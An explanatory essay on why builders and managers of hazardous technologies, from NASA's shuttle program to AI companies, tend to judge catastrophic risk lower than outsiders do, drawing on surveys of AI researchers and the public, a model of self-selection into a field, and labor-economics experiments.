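# How self-selection, motivated reasoning and the gradual acceptance of anomalies shape technology insiders' views of risk

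## Insiders, outsiders and the reasons their risk estimates differ

People who build or run a hazardous technology often judge it to be safer than outsiders do. To explain the difference, labor economists study who takes dangerous jobs, psychologists study how people's interests affect the way they weigh evidence, and sociologists have examined the files of organizations that had accidents, especially NASA. Their work matters to company boards, regulators and forecasters, who must decide how much to trust insiders' low estimates of the probability of catastrophe. Those insiders know the technology best, but they also stand to lose most if anyone stops it.

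California officials now face this problem regularly. The Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, often called SB 53, requires the largest AI developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. The summaries are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule set by the developer, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). California State Assembly staff who analyzed an earlier version of the bill noted that it set no particular standards for these disclosures and required developers only to explain whether and how they assess and manage risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

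In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic made one such estimate, rating as "very low" the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument and agreed with the conclusion, but found the evidence inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's size, framing and coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR was persuaded instead by its own tests of the model and by the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field. With Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. By August, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic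 was itself less confident in its assessment of a newer, unreleased model, because its most concrete tests no longer detected gains in ability.

Most boards and judges cannot run tests, as METR could. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article, examines an extreme example of their position. Plaintiffs had sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, arguing that it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. CERN's physicists saw "no conceivable danger." No judge could follow the calculations, and excluding experts with a stake in the outcome would have left none, since all of them were "either afraid for their livelihoods or afraid for their lives." The article proposes that courts look at what a layperson can examine: how new the theory is, how likely the work is to contain errors, how the group's culture treats doubt,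 and who gains from the answer.

The article borrows a formula from three Oxford philosophers, Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg, that shows why those human questions carry so much weight. An expert's probability of disaster holds only if the expert's argument is sound. Write X for the disaster and A for a sound argument:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the expert puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion. In one database of life-science papers, journals had retracted at least 6.3 in every 100,000. If that is the chance that the expert's argument fails, and if a failed argument leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster (a figure chosen purely for illustration), then the right-hand term, the risk from a failed argument, is about 6 in 100 million. That is some sixty times the expert's figure, so the overall risk depends far more on how likely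 the expert is to be wrong than on the probability the expert states.

### Who counts as an insider

An insider is someone who works on a technology, or for an organization that builds or runs it. An outsider neither works for the enterprise nor has money in it, and may be a member of the public, an independent expert or a forecaster. It often matters whether an insider is a worker who designs, tests and operates the technology, a manager who sets schedules and approves launches, or an executive who answers for the whole organization.

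In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, his appendix to the official report on the 1986 Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates at NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. The high figures came from working engineers and the very low ones from management. He pointed out that management's figure implied NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

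Rank explains only part of the difference in risk estimates. Feynman collected four estimates of the chance that the main engine would fail. Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer, said 1 in 10,000. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center said 1 in 300, while the NASA management to whom they reported said 1 in 100,000. An independent engineer who consulted for NASA thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable. The two groups of engineers differed by a factor of more than thirty, and the group whose employer had built the engine was more confident. The consultant had no engine to defend, but his work for NASA means he was not strictly an outsider.

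Surveys tend to group different kinds of insiders together. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compared 212 members of the public with 76 AI "practitioners," who included both academics and people in industry. A university lecturer and a developer at an AI company are both insiders, since both work on the technology, but they have different things to lose.

Outsiders are not a neutral baseline either. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience taken before a public event on AI risk at Harvard. The median answer for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was in the 40–60% band, compared with a median of 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. The wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced between the two surveys. But people who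 attend an event on AI risk are self-selected too, and a regulator who used them as the baseline would find a large insider bias whether or not one existed.

### Thinking a danger small and minding it less

A test pilot may take a job because she thinks the aircraft is safe, or she may think it is dangerous but mind the danger less than other people would. Perceived risk is how likely a person believes harm to be, which may differ from the true probability. Risk tolerance is the willingness to accept a given danger. A workforce with high risk tolerance could still estimate risk accurately. Its estimates become a problem for anyone who relies on them when it fills up with people who think the danger is small.

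Researchers often conflate risk perception with risk tolerance. Hunter (2002), in *Risk Perception and Risk Tolerance in Aircraft Pilots*, developed separate measures of each for the US Federal Aviation Administration and tested them on visitors to an aviation website, about 400 of whom finished every exercise. His definition of risk includes the severity of an accident as well as its probability. Pilots who saw more risk in a situation tended to be less tolerant of it, but the relation was mild, which suggests that one measure cannot substitute for the other. Risk perception had a small but significant correlation with the number of hazardous flying incidents that pilots reported, but to Hunter's surprise, risk tolerance had no significant correlation with it. The pilots were volunteers describing their own histories, so this result is suggestive at best.

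Risk tolerance also depends on the goal. Hunter cites a survey in which pilots were more willing to take risks to get home for Thanksgiving and Christmas than to fly medicine to a remote village. Similarly, an engineer who expects great things from a technology may accept a risk that an outsider would refuse, even if they agree on how large it is. A board therefore needs to ask its engineers both how likely a disaster is and how likely it would have to be before they would stop.

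Sometimes a risk estimate is a statement of what is required rather than a belief or a preference. The range safety officer, Louis Ullian, had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a more reasonable failure rate for mature designs. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no crew, and that because the shuttle did, its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0." Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

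### Four processes that can lower the estimate, and a rival

The simplest process is self-selection. People who think a technology is dangerous are less likely to build it, so the staff starts out more confident in its safety than the pool of people who could have done the work. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* makes a similar argument about predictions of when human-level AI will arrive. People who are hopeful about AI progress for reasons unrelated to expertise seem more likely to enter the field, so its forecasts should run early even if everyone in it is well informed.

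Selection continues after people are hired. An employee who grows worried may quit, and the next staff survey will miss that opinion, so the average risk estimate falls even though nobody who stayed has changed their mind. Treating the views of those who remain as the views of everyone who ever worked there is survivorship bias. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) points to a series of public departures by safety and governance researchers from the leading AI companies between 2024 and 2026, including those of Jan Leike and Daniel Kokotajlo.

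The job and the pay can also change what a person believes after joining. Cognitive dissonance is the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash with one's own conduct, and a worker can relieve it by deciding that the work is safe. Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence so as to reach a conclusion one has a reason to want. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) explains why such a bias might persist. A little optimism about the future typically makes a person feel much better now, and it seldom changes decisions enough to make the results much worse. This calculation covers losses that fall on the believer, so there is even less to restrain optimism when an accident would mostly harm strangers.

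Finally, an organization can shift its own standards. An anomaly is an observation that should not occur under the design or the rules, and a near miss is an event that could have ended in disaster but by luck did not. When anomalies recur without disaster, staff may come to treat them as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this the normalization of deviance after studying the Challenger launch. Barkett and colleagues write that the process "does not require villains." Vaughan had looked for misconduct but found people following procedure, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

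A rival to these four explanations is that insiders know more. They have accurate information about the technology that outsiders lack, and it may well show that the danger is small. AI Impacts concedes that expertise is hard to rule out as the reason people in the field forecast differently from everyone else. At NASA, however, the engineers were closer to the hardware than their managers and gave higher estimates of the risk, so better information is a poor explanation for management's confidence. This is a single case, famous because a shuttle was lost, and it may not be typical.

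### Why honest and able people are no answer

Managers often answer doubts about insiders' risk estimates by vouching for the people who made them, saying that they are careful, have families and would never work on something they thought might kill everyone. Even if all of this is true of every insider, their average estimate can still be too low.

*Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) shows why rational agents who start from different opinions tend to be overoptimistic about the actions they choose. Each picks the action that looks most likely to succeed. Because everyone's judgment contains some error, people are more likely to choose an action whose chances they have overrated than one whose chances they have underrated. The people pursuing a project therefore tend to overrate it, though none of them has made a mistake in reasoning. The same result applies to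 safety if success means running without a disaster. The model depends on people keeping their starting opinions. Engineers who asked why so many capable colleagues had turned the job down, and revised their own view accordingly, would undo some of the bias. Van den Steen's earlier working paper on the same mechanism, *Skill or Luck?*, showed that such agents also credit their successes to skill more than an outsider would, so insiders will see ten years without a disaster as a sign of competence when some of it may have been luck.

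*The Black Hole Case* relies heavily on depositions and compelled documents, which might reveal who suppressed a doubt or talked themselves into feeling comfortable with the risk. These tools are suited to finding motivated reasoning, but they would not detect overconfidence caused by self-selection alone, because each witness would truthfully describe reaching a sincere belief by sensible steps. Evidence of that selection would come from the people who never applied to join the group.

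### Putting estimates on one scale

Comparing insiders' risk estimates with outsiders' requires a scale that keeps gaps between small probabilities visible. Percentage points are unsuitable because subtracting five of them from an estimate of 1% gives a negative number. The usual alternative is log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1−p). A probability of 1% means odds of 1 to 99, and the logarithm of 1/99 is about −4.6. The log-odds of a 1 in 100,000 probability are about −11.5, and those of 50% are exactly 0. A log-odds value L converts back to a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−L), which always gives a number between 0 and 1.

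Adding a fixed amount on this scale multiplies the odds by a fixed factor. For instance, adding 1.1 roughly triples the odds, which turns a probability of 1% into about 3% and 50% into about 75%.

Measuring disagreements in log-odds can also change which ones look large. The Harvard audience and the AI researchers differed by about 45 percentage points, while NASA's engineers and managers, who worked on the same vehicle, differed by barely one. In log-odds, the first gap is about 2.9 and the NASA gap is about 6.9, or a factor of a thousand in the odds.

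### The order of the checks

Someone holding an insider's estimate can take the checks in this order:

1. Measure the gap, by putting the same question to insiders and outsiders. If there is none, there is little to explain.
2. Find out who joined, and who could have joined and stayed away.
3. Find out who left and what they believed when they went. At the AI companies, look as well for people who joined because they were worried, and who stayed.
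4. Ask what the danger of the job, the pay and the person's role do to belief.
5. Read the organization's record of anomalies, and work out whether its standards slipped or its engineers learned something.
6. Test whether the insiders are simply better informed, since every earlier check can come out badly for people who are nonetheless right.
7. Shift the estimate, in log-odds, by as much as the findings justify, and then see which safeguards would shrink the bias at its source.

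## Measuring the gap between insiders and outsiders

Insiders and outsiders can appear to disagree about a risk only because researchers asked one group about a larger harm, or asked one group a year earlier. To show that a gap is real, researchers must ask both groups the same question, with the same definition of harm, at about the same time. They must also report the response rate and record each insider's job and employer. There are now many surveys about AI, but most don't meet all of these requirements.

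Similar labels for harm can have very different definitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) forecasts a "major harm event," in which AI kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Noetel's *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study in which 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025 and gave 18 of them more than a 10% chance of causing "catastrophic" outcomes. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes these outcomes as harms such as a million deaths, $100 billion in damage or the collapse of democratic norms. The catastrophic threshold for deaths is 20,000 times the major one, but the financial threshold is the same, so a cyberattack that did $100 billion in damage could count as both.

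The size of the gap depends on when people are surveyed, because groups change their minds at different speeds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 with those from the following spring. The question used a scale of technological importance on which credit cards score 7 and electricity scores 8. Experts' average forecast for AI's impact by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06, while the public's barely moved, from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap grew by about a fifth in nine months.

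A percentage reported in a survey may not be a probability. When the Institute launched this panel of forecasters in 2025, it announced that experts gave a 23% chance of very rapid AI progress by 2030. Commenters on *Introducing LEAP*, the launch post, pointed out that the question had asked what share of the panel would decide in 2030 that the rapid scenario fitted best. A forecaster who expected that share to be 23% would have given the same answer whether barely confident or almost certain. The Institute corrected its wording. Anyone who had already converted the 23% to log-odds and compared it with another group's probability would have been comparing a predicted share of the panel with a probability.

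### AI researchers and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in April 2025, comes close to a matched comparison. Pew surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. It drew the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and it cautions that their answers represent only the experts who responded. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public.

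The mix of men and women among the experts explains only a small part of that difference. Of those experts, 63% of the men but only 36% of the women expected a positive effect. The overall figure was 56%, so roughly three-quarters of those who answered were men. If half had been women, the experts' figure would have been about 50%, still almost three times the public's.

Experts and the public disagree mostly about AI's benefits. When Pew asked about particular dangers, they often agreed. 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, as were 55% of each about biased decisions. Majorities of both worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. Job losses were an exception, with 56% of the public but 25% of experts highly concerned.

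Pew's split by employer is more useful to someone assessing a company's risk estimate. Among experts at universities, 60% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of experts at private companies and 59% of the public. The company experts don't seem to be more trusting in general, because their confidence in the government was similar to that of the university experts. They may know something reassuring about how their employers work, or they may have wanted to think well of them.

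*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar views of AI's benefits in a larger survey. A team at University College London surveyed 4,260 researchers from around the world in the summer of 2024. Only 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the UK public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of researchers thought AI could have no positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public. But when both groups picked harms from a list, they chose the same top three: disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

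The comparison is between researchers worldwide and members of the British public who were surveyed a year earlier, although the team found no substantial differences between UK-based researchers and the rest. The response rate is a bigger problem. The team emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and reports a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the number who started the survey. The answers it analyzed came from about 4% of those invited. If 29% of the other 96% thought the risks outweighed the benefits, the gap between researchers and the public would disappear. Nothing suggests that so many of them hold this view, but the survey can't rule this out.

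O'Donovan and colleagues also asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted 3,718 written answers into categories. Only 3.4% concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation. A further 4.0% concerned alignment and control, meaning whether AI will act in line with human values and stay under human control. The researchers emphasize this result and see it as a corrective to the attention that existential risk receives.

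But the question measures which worry comes first and reveals little about how probable anyone thinks extinction is. A researcher who puts that probability at 10% may still write "misinformation," because it is already happening. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, notes that roughly 40% of respondents to an AI Impacts survey gave catastrophic outcomes more than a 10% chance. The London team reasonably objects that asking for a single probability, as that survey did, hides people's uncertainty. Still, the team's own question can't show that researchers think the probability is low. The team also has no answers from the public to compare with the 3.4%, so the figure does not measure a gap between researchers and the public.

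In the London survey, researchers in firms were more likely than those at universities to agree that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Almost none of them named environmental harm as their main worry, compared with 2% at universities, but they were more likely to name jobs (9% against 7%) and hype (7% against 4%). The two groups barely differed on whether AI companies should need creators' permission to train models on their work. These results don't simply show that companies are complacent. An employer may make some risks easier to see and others easier to overlook. If so, no single correction for "works at a company" will suit every question.

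Field's own survey is much smaller, with 111 respondents from about 1,090 people emailed. It asked them directly whether catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AI safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people in industry 3.57. There were only 10 safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that supported the survey, so it is hardly surprising that they differed from everyone else. With only 18 respondents from industry, the difference between academics and industry is about one standard error and could easily be due to chance.

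Field argues that skeptics may simply not know the safety literature. People were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated if they were more familiar with instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as self-preservation. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. The causation could also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety. Field randomly assigned people to read either one of three warnings about technology or a *Wired* article that avoided existential risk, and their opinions hardly changed. This result doesn't support the idea that skeptics only need to hear the arguments, though a short passage is a weak test of what years of reading might do.

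### When experts expect more harm than the public

The gap is reversed in the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. Between May 19 and June 10, 2026, the institute asked for the probability of a major AI-driven harm event, as defined above, by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, said 70%. The experts' odds were roughly three times the public's, a difference of about 1.1 in log-odds.

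A few weeks earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same panel a question close to Pew's. In that survey, 57.5% of experts and 42.0% of the public said AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. The experts were more hopeful about AI overall and also thought a major disaster more likely. These views are consistent if the experts expect AI to have larger effects, both good and bad. *Introducing LEAP* reports that in the panel's first three rounds, the public's median forecast was for less AI progress than the experts' in 71% of comparisons. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey in which 41% of AI scientists, but only 21% of the public, saw both high risks and high benefits. The gap between 56% and 17% in Pew's survey therefore doesn't prove that experts underrate the danger, because the question was about AI's overall effect.

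The size of the gap also depends on which outsiders are surveyed. The experts' figures in the Pew survey and the panel are almost identical, at 56% and 57.5%, but the public's are 17% and 42%. The surveys were more than a year and a half apart, and the panel's public consists largely of especially engaged participants from earlier research. The Institute reweights their answers to match the US population, which can correct for age or education but probably not for how much participants enjoy forecasting.

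More seriously, many of the panel's experts are not insiders. At its launch it had 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. More than half therefore came from economics or policy, and most of them presumably neither build AI nor work for a company that does. Only 20 worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The Institute's summary of the 2026 risk forecasts gives a single median for all experts, so the 62% shows that informed people can be more worried than the public without showing what the builders think. (Experts were also more worried than superforecasters in a 2022 forecasting tournament.)

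The launch post does compare the types of expert on AI progress. The Institute ran 408 pairwise comparisons between computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and found statistically significant differences in 32. Chance would produce about 20, and the Institute concluded that there were no discernible differences between the groups. That counts against the popular idea that people in the AI industry expect faster progress than other experts. It doesn't show whether they think the same progress is safer, and a difference specific to the leading companies could easily be missed in a group of 76 with only 20 people from those companies. The chief executives may be a separate case, because Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk of xAI have publicly predicted much faster progress than the panel's median expert.

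People who disagree about how fast AI will progress can appear to disagree about how dangerous it is. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its experts for the probability that, by 2050, an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. The median was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid. These answers differ by about 1.65 in log-odds, which is more than the gap between experts and the public on the major harm event. Two people could therefore agree on the risk in each scenario and still give very different overall estimates, because one expects slow progress and the other expects rapid progress. A board comparing its engineers with outside critics should ask both groups for the risk under the same scenario and, separately, how likely that scenario is.

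### The certainty trough

Insiders' confidence may also depend on how close they are to the work. *The Certainty Trough* (MacKenzie, 1998) argues that people slightly removed from a technology trust it more than the people closest to it do. MacKenzie, a sociologist who had studied the guidance systems of ballistic missiles, plots uncertainty about a technology against distance from the people who produce the knowledge about it. Those who run the tests are fairly uncertain, since they know how much judgment went into the results. Uncertainty is lowest among people who are committed to the program and use the results but did not produce them. It is highest among people who distrust the institutions behind the technology or back a rival one. The low point in the middle is the trough, and Feynman's confident NASA managers, one step removed from the engineers, would be in it.

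If that pattern is common, an estimate from an executive deserves more suspicion than one from an engineer at the same company, though the engineer may still be wrong. In *Seductive Simulations?* (2005), Myanna Lahsen used interviews and observation to examine the idea among scientists who build and use general circulation models, the computer models that project climate change. She found that the builders were sometimes worse than some of the users at spotting the models' shortcomings. She also had trouble deciding who counted as a producer and who as a user, because people at several sites contribute to a model. Large AI systems probably raise the same difficulty, since an engineer who trains one may produce knowledge about its training but only use the results of someone else's safety tests.

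O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that their survey supports the same pattern in AI, with more uncertainty among the researchers closest to the technology, but the evidence they report does not establish this. It shows that researchers disagree about what to worry about, but people who disagree can each be quite sure of their own views. On the question about training data, where unsure respondents can be counted, 5% of researchers answered "don't know," compared with 25% of the British public.

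The survey also misses the middle of the curve, because it covers researchers, and other surveys cover the public, but neither has a separate group of executives, investors or officials who are committed to AI without doing the research. The team asked how far each respondent's job involves AI, which could have served as a rough measure of distance, but did not include this among the five variables it tested against people's worries. The sample includes social scientists who study AI and researchers who apply it in other fields, so even the "closest" group is a mixture.

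In a direct test, a company's engineers, managers and executives and a group of outside experts would all estimate the probability of the same defined harm. Each person would give a best guess and a range. If MacKenzie is right, the managers and executives should give the narrowest ranges.

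## Who joins a dangerous enterprise

People who join an organization may already believe, before they start, that its technology is safer than outsiders think. People can self-select into a job because they mind its dangers less than others do or because they see little danger in it.

Only sorting by belief lowers the staff's average risk estimate, though a staff sorted by tolerance shouldn't decide alone whether to proceed.

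### A model of joining

Suppose everyone qualified to work on a technology has seen the same evidence, but they disagree about the probability that it will cause a disaster. Their estimates, in log-odds, follow a normal distribution centered on 10% (a log-odds of −2.20) with a standard deviation of 1.2, so about two-thirds of the estimates are between 3% and 27%. Everyone whose estimate is below 10% joins, and everyone else stays away.

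The joiners' average comes from the formula for a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal distribution with everything on one side of a cutoff removed. If X is normal with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the mean of the values below a cutoff c is

E[X | X < c] = μ − σ × φ(α)/Φ(α), where α = (c − μ)/σ

Here φ(α) is the height of the standard normal curve at α, and Φ(α) is the share of the curve's area below α. With the cutoff at the center, α is 0, φ is 0.399 and Φ is 0.5. The joiners' mean is −2.20 − 1.2 × 0.798, or about −3.15, which converts to about 4%. By symmetry, the people who stayed away have a mean of about −1.24, or 22%. Averaging the percentages themselves gives roughly 5% and 24%. On the same evidence, the joiners' odds are about a seventh of the others'.

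The joiners also agree with one another more than the whole pool did. The standard deviation of their log-odds is 0.72. A board that polled them would find low estimates and little disagreement, and might take the agreement as a sign that the estimates were reliable, even though the cutoff had produced it.

The 10% figure in the model need not be right. If the true probability is 4%, the joiners are right and the pool as a whole is too worried. A large gap can appear even when neither side knows more than the other.

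How far the joiners' average moves depends on how many people refuse:

| Share of the pool that joins | Joiners' average estimate | Average estimate of those who stay away |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8% | 48% |
| 50% | 4% | 22% |
| 10% | 1.3% | 12% |

If nearly everyone who could do the work agrees to do it, self-selection can't have made the group much less worried on average, even if the few who refused were very worried. Self-selection is more of a concern in a field that most qualified people avoid.

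The sharp cutoff exaggerates the effect, because people differ in their tolerance for risk as well as their beliefs about it. Suppose instead that each person joins if she thinks the risk is below the highest she would accept. These limits are also centered on 10%, vary as much as the beliefs and are unrelated to them. Half the pool still joins, but the joiners' average risk estimate is now about 5% and their average limit is about 18%, so they see less danger than the pool does and would accept more. If the limits vary three times as much as the beliefs, the joiners' average estimate is about 8%. Salary, location and interest in the subject would likewise weaken sorting by belief.

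### Picking what looks best

In the joining model, people accept or refuse a single technology. Real engineers can often choose among many jobs, which strengthens Van den Steen's result that people tend to overrate the option they pick. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay, quotes a calculation in which all the options are equally good but each estimate contains a random error. Someone who picks the best-looking of three options will, on average, overrate it by about 0.85 standard deviations of that error, compared with about two for thirty options. The ablest people tend to have the most offers, so their ability may protect them less than a board would expect, though they may also make smaller errors about each offer.

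Van den Steen showed that the same mechanism leads people to overestimate the precision of their estimates and their control over the outcome. An insider with these biases would give too narrow a range for the risk and rely too heavily on operators to step in when something goes wrong. Such narrow ranges are common in business. According to *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022), when chief financial officers gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's annual return, the actual return fell inside only 33% of the time. But the officers may have become overconfident after reaching the job, so this doesn't show that selection caused their overconfidence.

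*Overconfidence in Labor Markets* also cites a laboratory experiment by Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo (1999) that provides evidence for sorting by belief. Participants decided whether to enter a market where their rewards depended on their performance relative to others, and people who overrated themselves were more likely to enter. Too many people entered, especially when they had volunteered for the experiment knowing that skill would matter. They seemed to overlook that their rivals had volunteered for the same reason. The experiment concerned beliefs about skill, not danger, but an engineer could make a similar mistake by treating her colleagues' confidence as independent support for her own, when all of them took the job because they were confident.

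Hiring adds a second round of sorting. In *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), Van den Steen argued that people prefer colleagues who share their beliefs, because they expect them to make what they consider the right decisions. Managers therefore screen for agreement, and applicants look for firms whose judgment they trust. Learning together on the job then brings colleagues' beliefs closer still.

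In the joining model, suppose that everyone below the 10% cutoff applies and managers hire only the half who are more confident that the product is safe. The staff then comes from the most confident quarter of the pool, and its average estimate falls from 4% to 2.4%. Managers could produce this result without asking about safety, simply by preferring candidates who are enthusiastic about the product, if enthusiasm tends to go with confidence in its safety.

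### When one optimist is enough

Some projects go ahead if a single group is willing. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg consider several agents who all want what is best for everyone and who could each take an initiative that would significantly affect the others. If each acts on her own judgment, someone will go ahead more often than is optimal.

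Suppose that a project would do more harm than good, and that each of 20 laboratories has an independent 5% chance of wrongly concluding the opposite. The probability that at least one of them goes ahead is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. It would be lower if the laboratories tended to make the same mistakes. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, starts from the winner's curse, a similar problem in auctions where the winning bidder may have paid too much, since everyone else thought the item was worth less.

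This affects risk estimates as well as decisions. In the joining model, the most optimistic of three people drawn at random from the pool will, on average, put the risk at about 4%. With thirty people, that average falls to about 1%. If thirty companies could develop a technology and only one does, a regulator who asks that company about the danger should expect a low estimate, even if all thirty have the same evidence.

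*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends people who act alone. They may well do good on balance, particularly if the majority is too cautious. But this argument is about whether their projects should go ahead, and a project can be worth doing even if the people doing it underrate the danger.

### Evidence from workers' choices

Labor economists have found plenty of sorting in dangerous jobs, but workers seem to sort mostly by how much risk they will tolerate. DeLeire and Levy (2004), in *Worker Sorting and the Risk of Death on the Job*, tested whether people with a strong aversion to the risk of dying at work choose safer occupations. They used family structure as a proxy for this aversion and estimated how the choice of occupation depended on its risk and other attributes. Among both men and women, single parents were the most averse to risk. Differences in the risk of death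 explained about a quarter of the tendency of men and women to work in different occupations. A single mother may turn down a logging job because her child depends on her, even if she agrees with the loggers about how dangerous it is.

Hersch and Viscusi came closer to separating tolerance from belief in *Cigarette Smoking, Seatbelt Use, and Differences in Wage-Risk Tradeoffs* (1990), because they measured how risky workers thought their own jobs were. They also recorded whether the workers smoked and wore seatbelts, and compared extra pay with extra perceived risk. The workers' pay implied that, on average, they put a value of $48,000 on avoiding an injury that would make them miss at least a day's work. At that rate, a worker who saw an additional 1-in-100 chance of such an injury would get about $480 more. The value was $81,000 for nonsmokers who wore seatbelts. Hersch and Viscusi found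 no evidence that smokers who didn't wear seatbelts got any extra pay for risk.

In a later article, *Cigarette Smokers as Job Risk Takers* (2001), Viscusi and Hersch reported that smokers chose riskier jobs than nonsmokers but received less total pay for the risk. This fits the idea that smokers mind danger less. But smokers were injured more often than nonsmokers in jobs with the same measured risk, so employers may have been less willing to pay them well for dangerous work.

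In these studies the workers themselves were in danger. An engineer at a nuclear plant or an AI company exposes many other people to risk, so research on work that people consider immoral may be more relevant. Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, had Swiss respondents rate industries from very moral to very immoral and compared the ratings with wages. After controlling for characteristics such as workers' age and experience, industries one standard deviation higher in perceived immorality paid 7.4% to 14.8% more, depending on which industries the researchers included and who rated them. The industries could still have differed in other ways.

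They therefore created labor markets in a laboratory. First, 240 participants played a dice game in which they could lie for money at the expense of another player and a UNICEF malaria fund. The researchers classed the 27.5% who lied only to their own advantage as less concerned about morality. Participants then competed for work advising a client. In some markets the job was to give honest advice, and in others it was to recommend the one option that would harm both the client and the malaria fund.

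Almost everyone offered to work when the job was honest, but when it was dishonest, participants with less moral concern offered 91% of the time, compared with 62% for everyone else. Wages for honest work settled near 2.90 Swiss francs, and dishonest work paid roughly 1.5 to 3 francs more. This premium grew over the 15 rounds, even though the people who refused could see what others were earning.

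The refusers may have wanted to prevent harm, or they may have wanted no personal part in it. A second experiment, with 354 participants, separated these motives. Workers had to pass on a false statement about gun deaths and transfer donations from a gun-safety group to the National Rifle Association. A computer filled any vacancy, so refusing the job prevented nothing. Someone who took the job, however, could pay 0.2 francs to make the transfer smaller, so anyone who cared only about consequences had a reason to join. Yet participants with more moral concern offered to work 79% of the time, compared with 97% for the others. People who object to an industry may therefore stay out even when they could reduce its harm from inside, although some people join AI companies for that purpose.

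In the second experiment, workers in the immoral jobs chose to pay to reduce harm 17 percentage points more often than workers in a parallel market chose to pay to increase a benefit. The researchers had expected these workers to behave worse, since the immoral jobs attracted people with less moral concern. Higher wages in the immoral jobs may have made the payment easier to afford. Even if self-selection leaves a workforce with fewer scruples, those workers will not necessarily be more careless on the job.

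In both experiments, people sorted themselves by their willingness to do harm. The researchers told every participant what harm the work would do, so the results can't show whether people who think a technology is safe are more likely to build it.

There is little direct evidence on engineers and scientists, and none of these studies followed them as they decided whether to enter a hazardous field. Schneider and colleagues recruited from the student pool of the University of Zurich and ETH, a technical university, so some participants may become engineers. In an online survey before the first experiment, participants with less moral concern said they were more willing to work in industries that other people considered immoral, but it is easier to say this than to take such a job. Schneider and colleagues also mention that Facebook struggled to attract top talent after the Cambridge Analytica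 scandal over its users' data, but this is only an anecdote about a company's reputation.

A better study would ask graduating engineers to estimate the probability of a defined disaster before they looked for work, and then record which of them entered the industry. Without such a study, the joining model shows how large the effect of sorting by belief could be, but the actual size of the effect in any industry is unknown.

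### Does dangerous work pay more?

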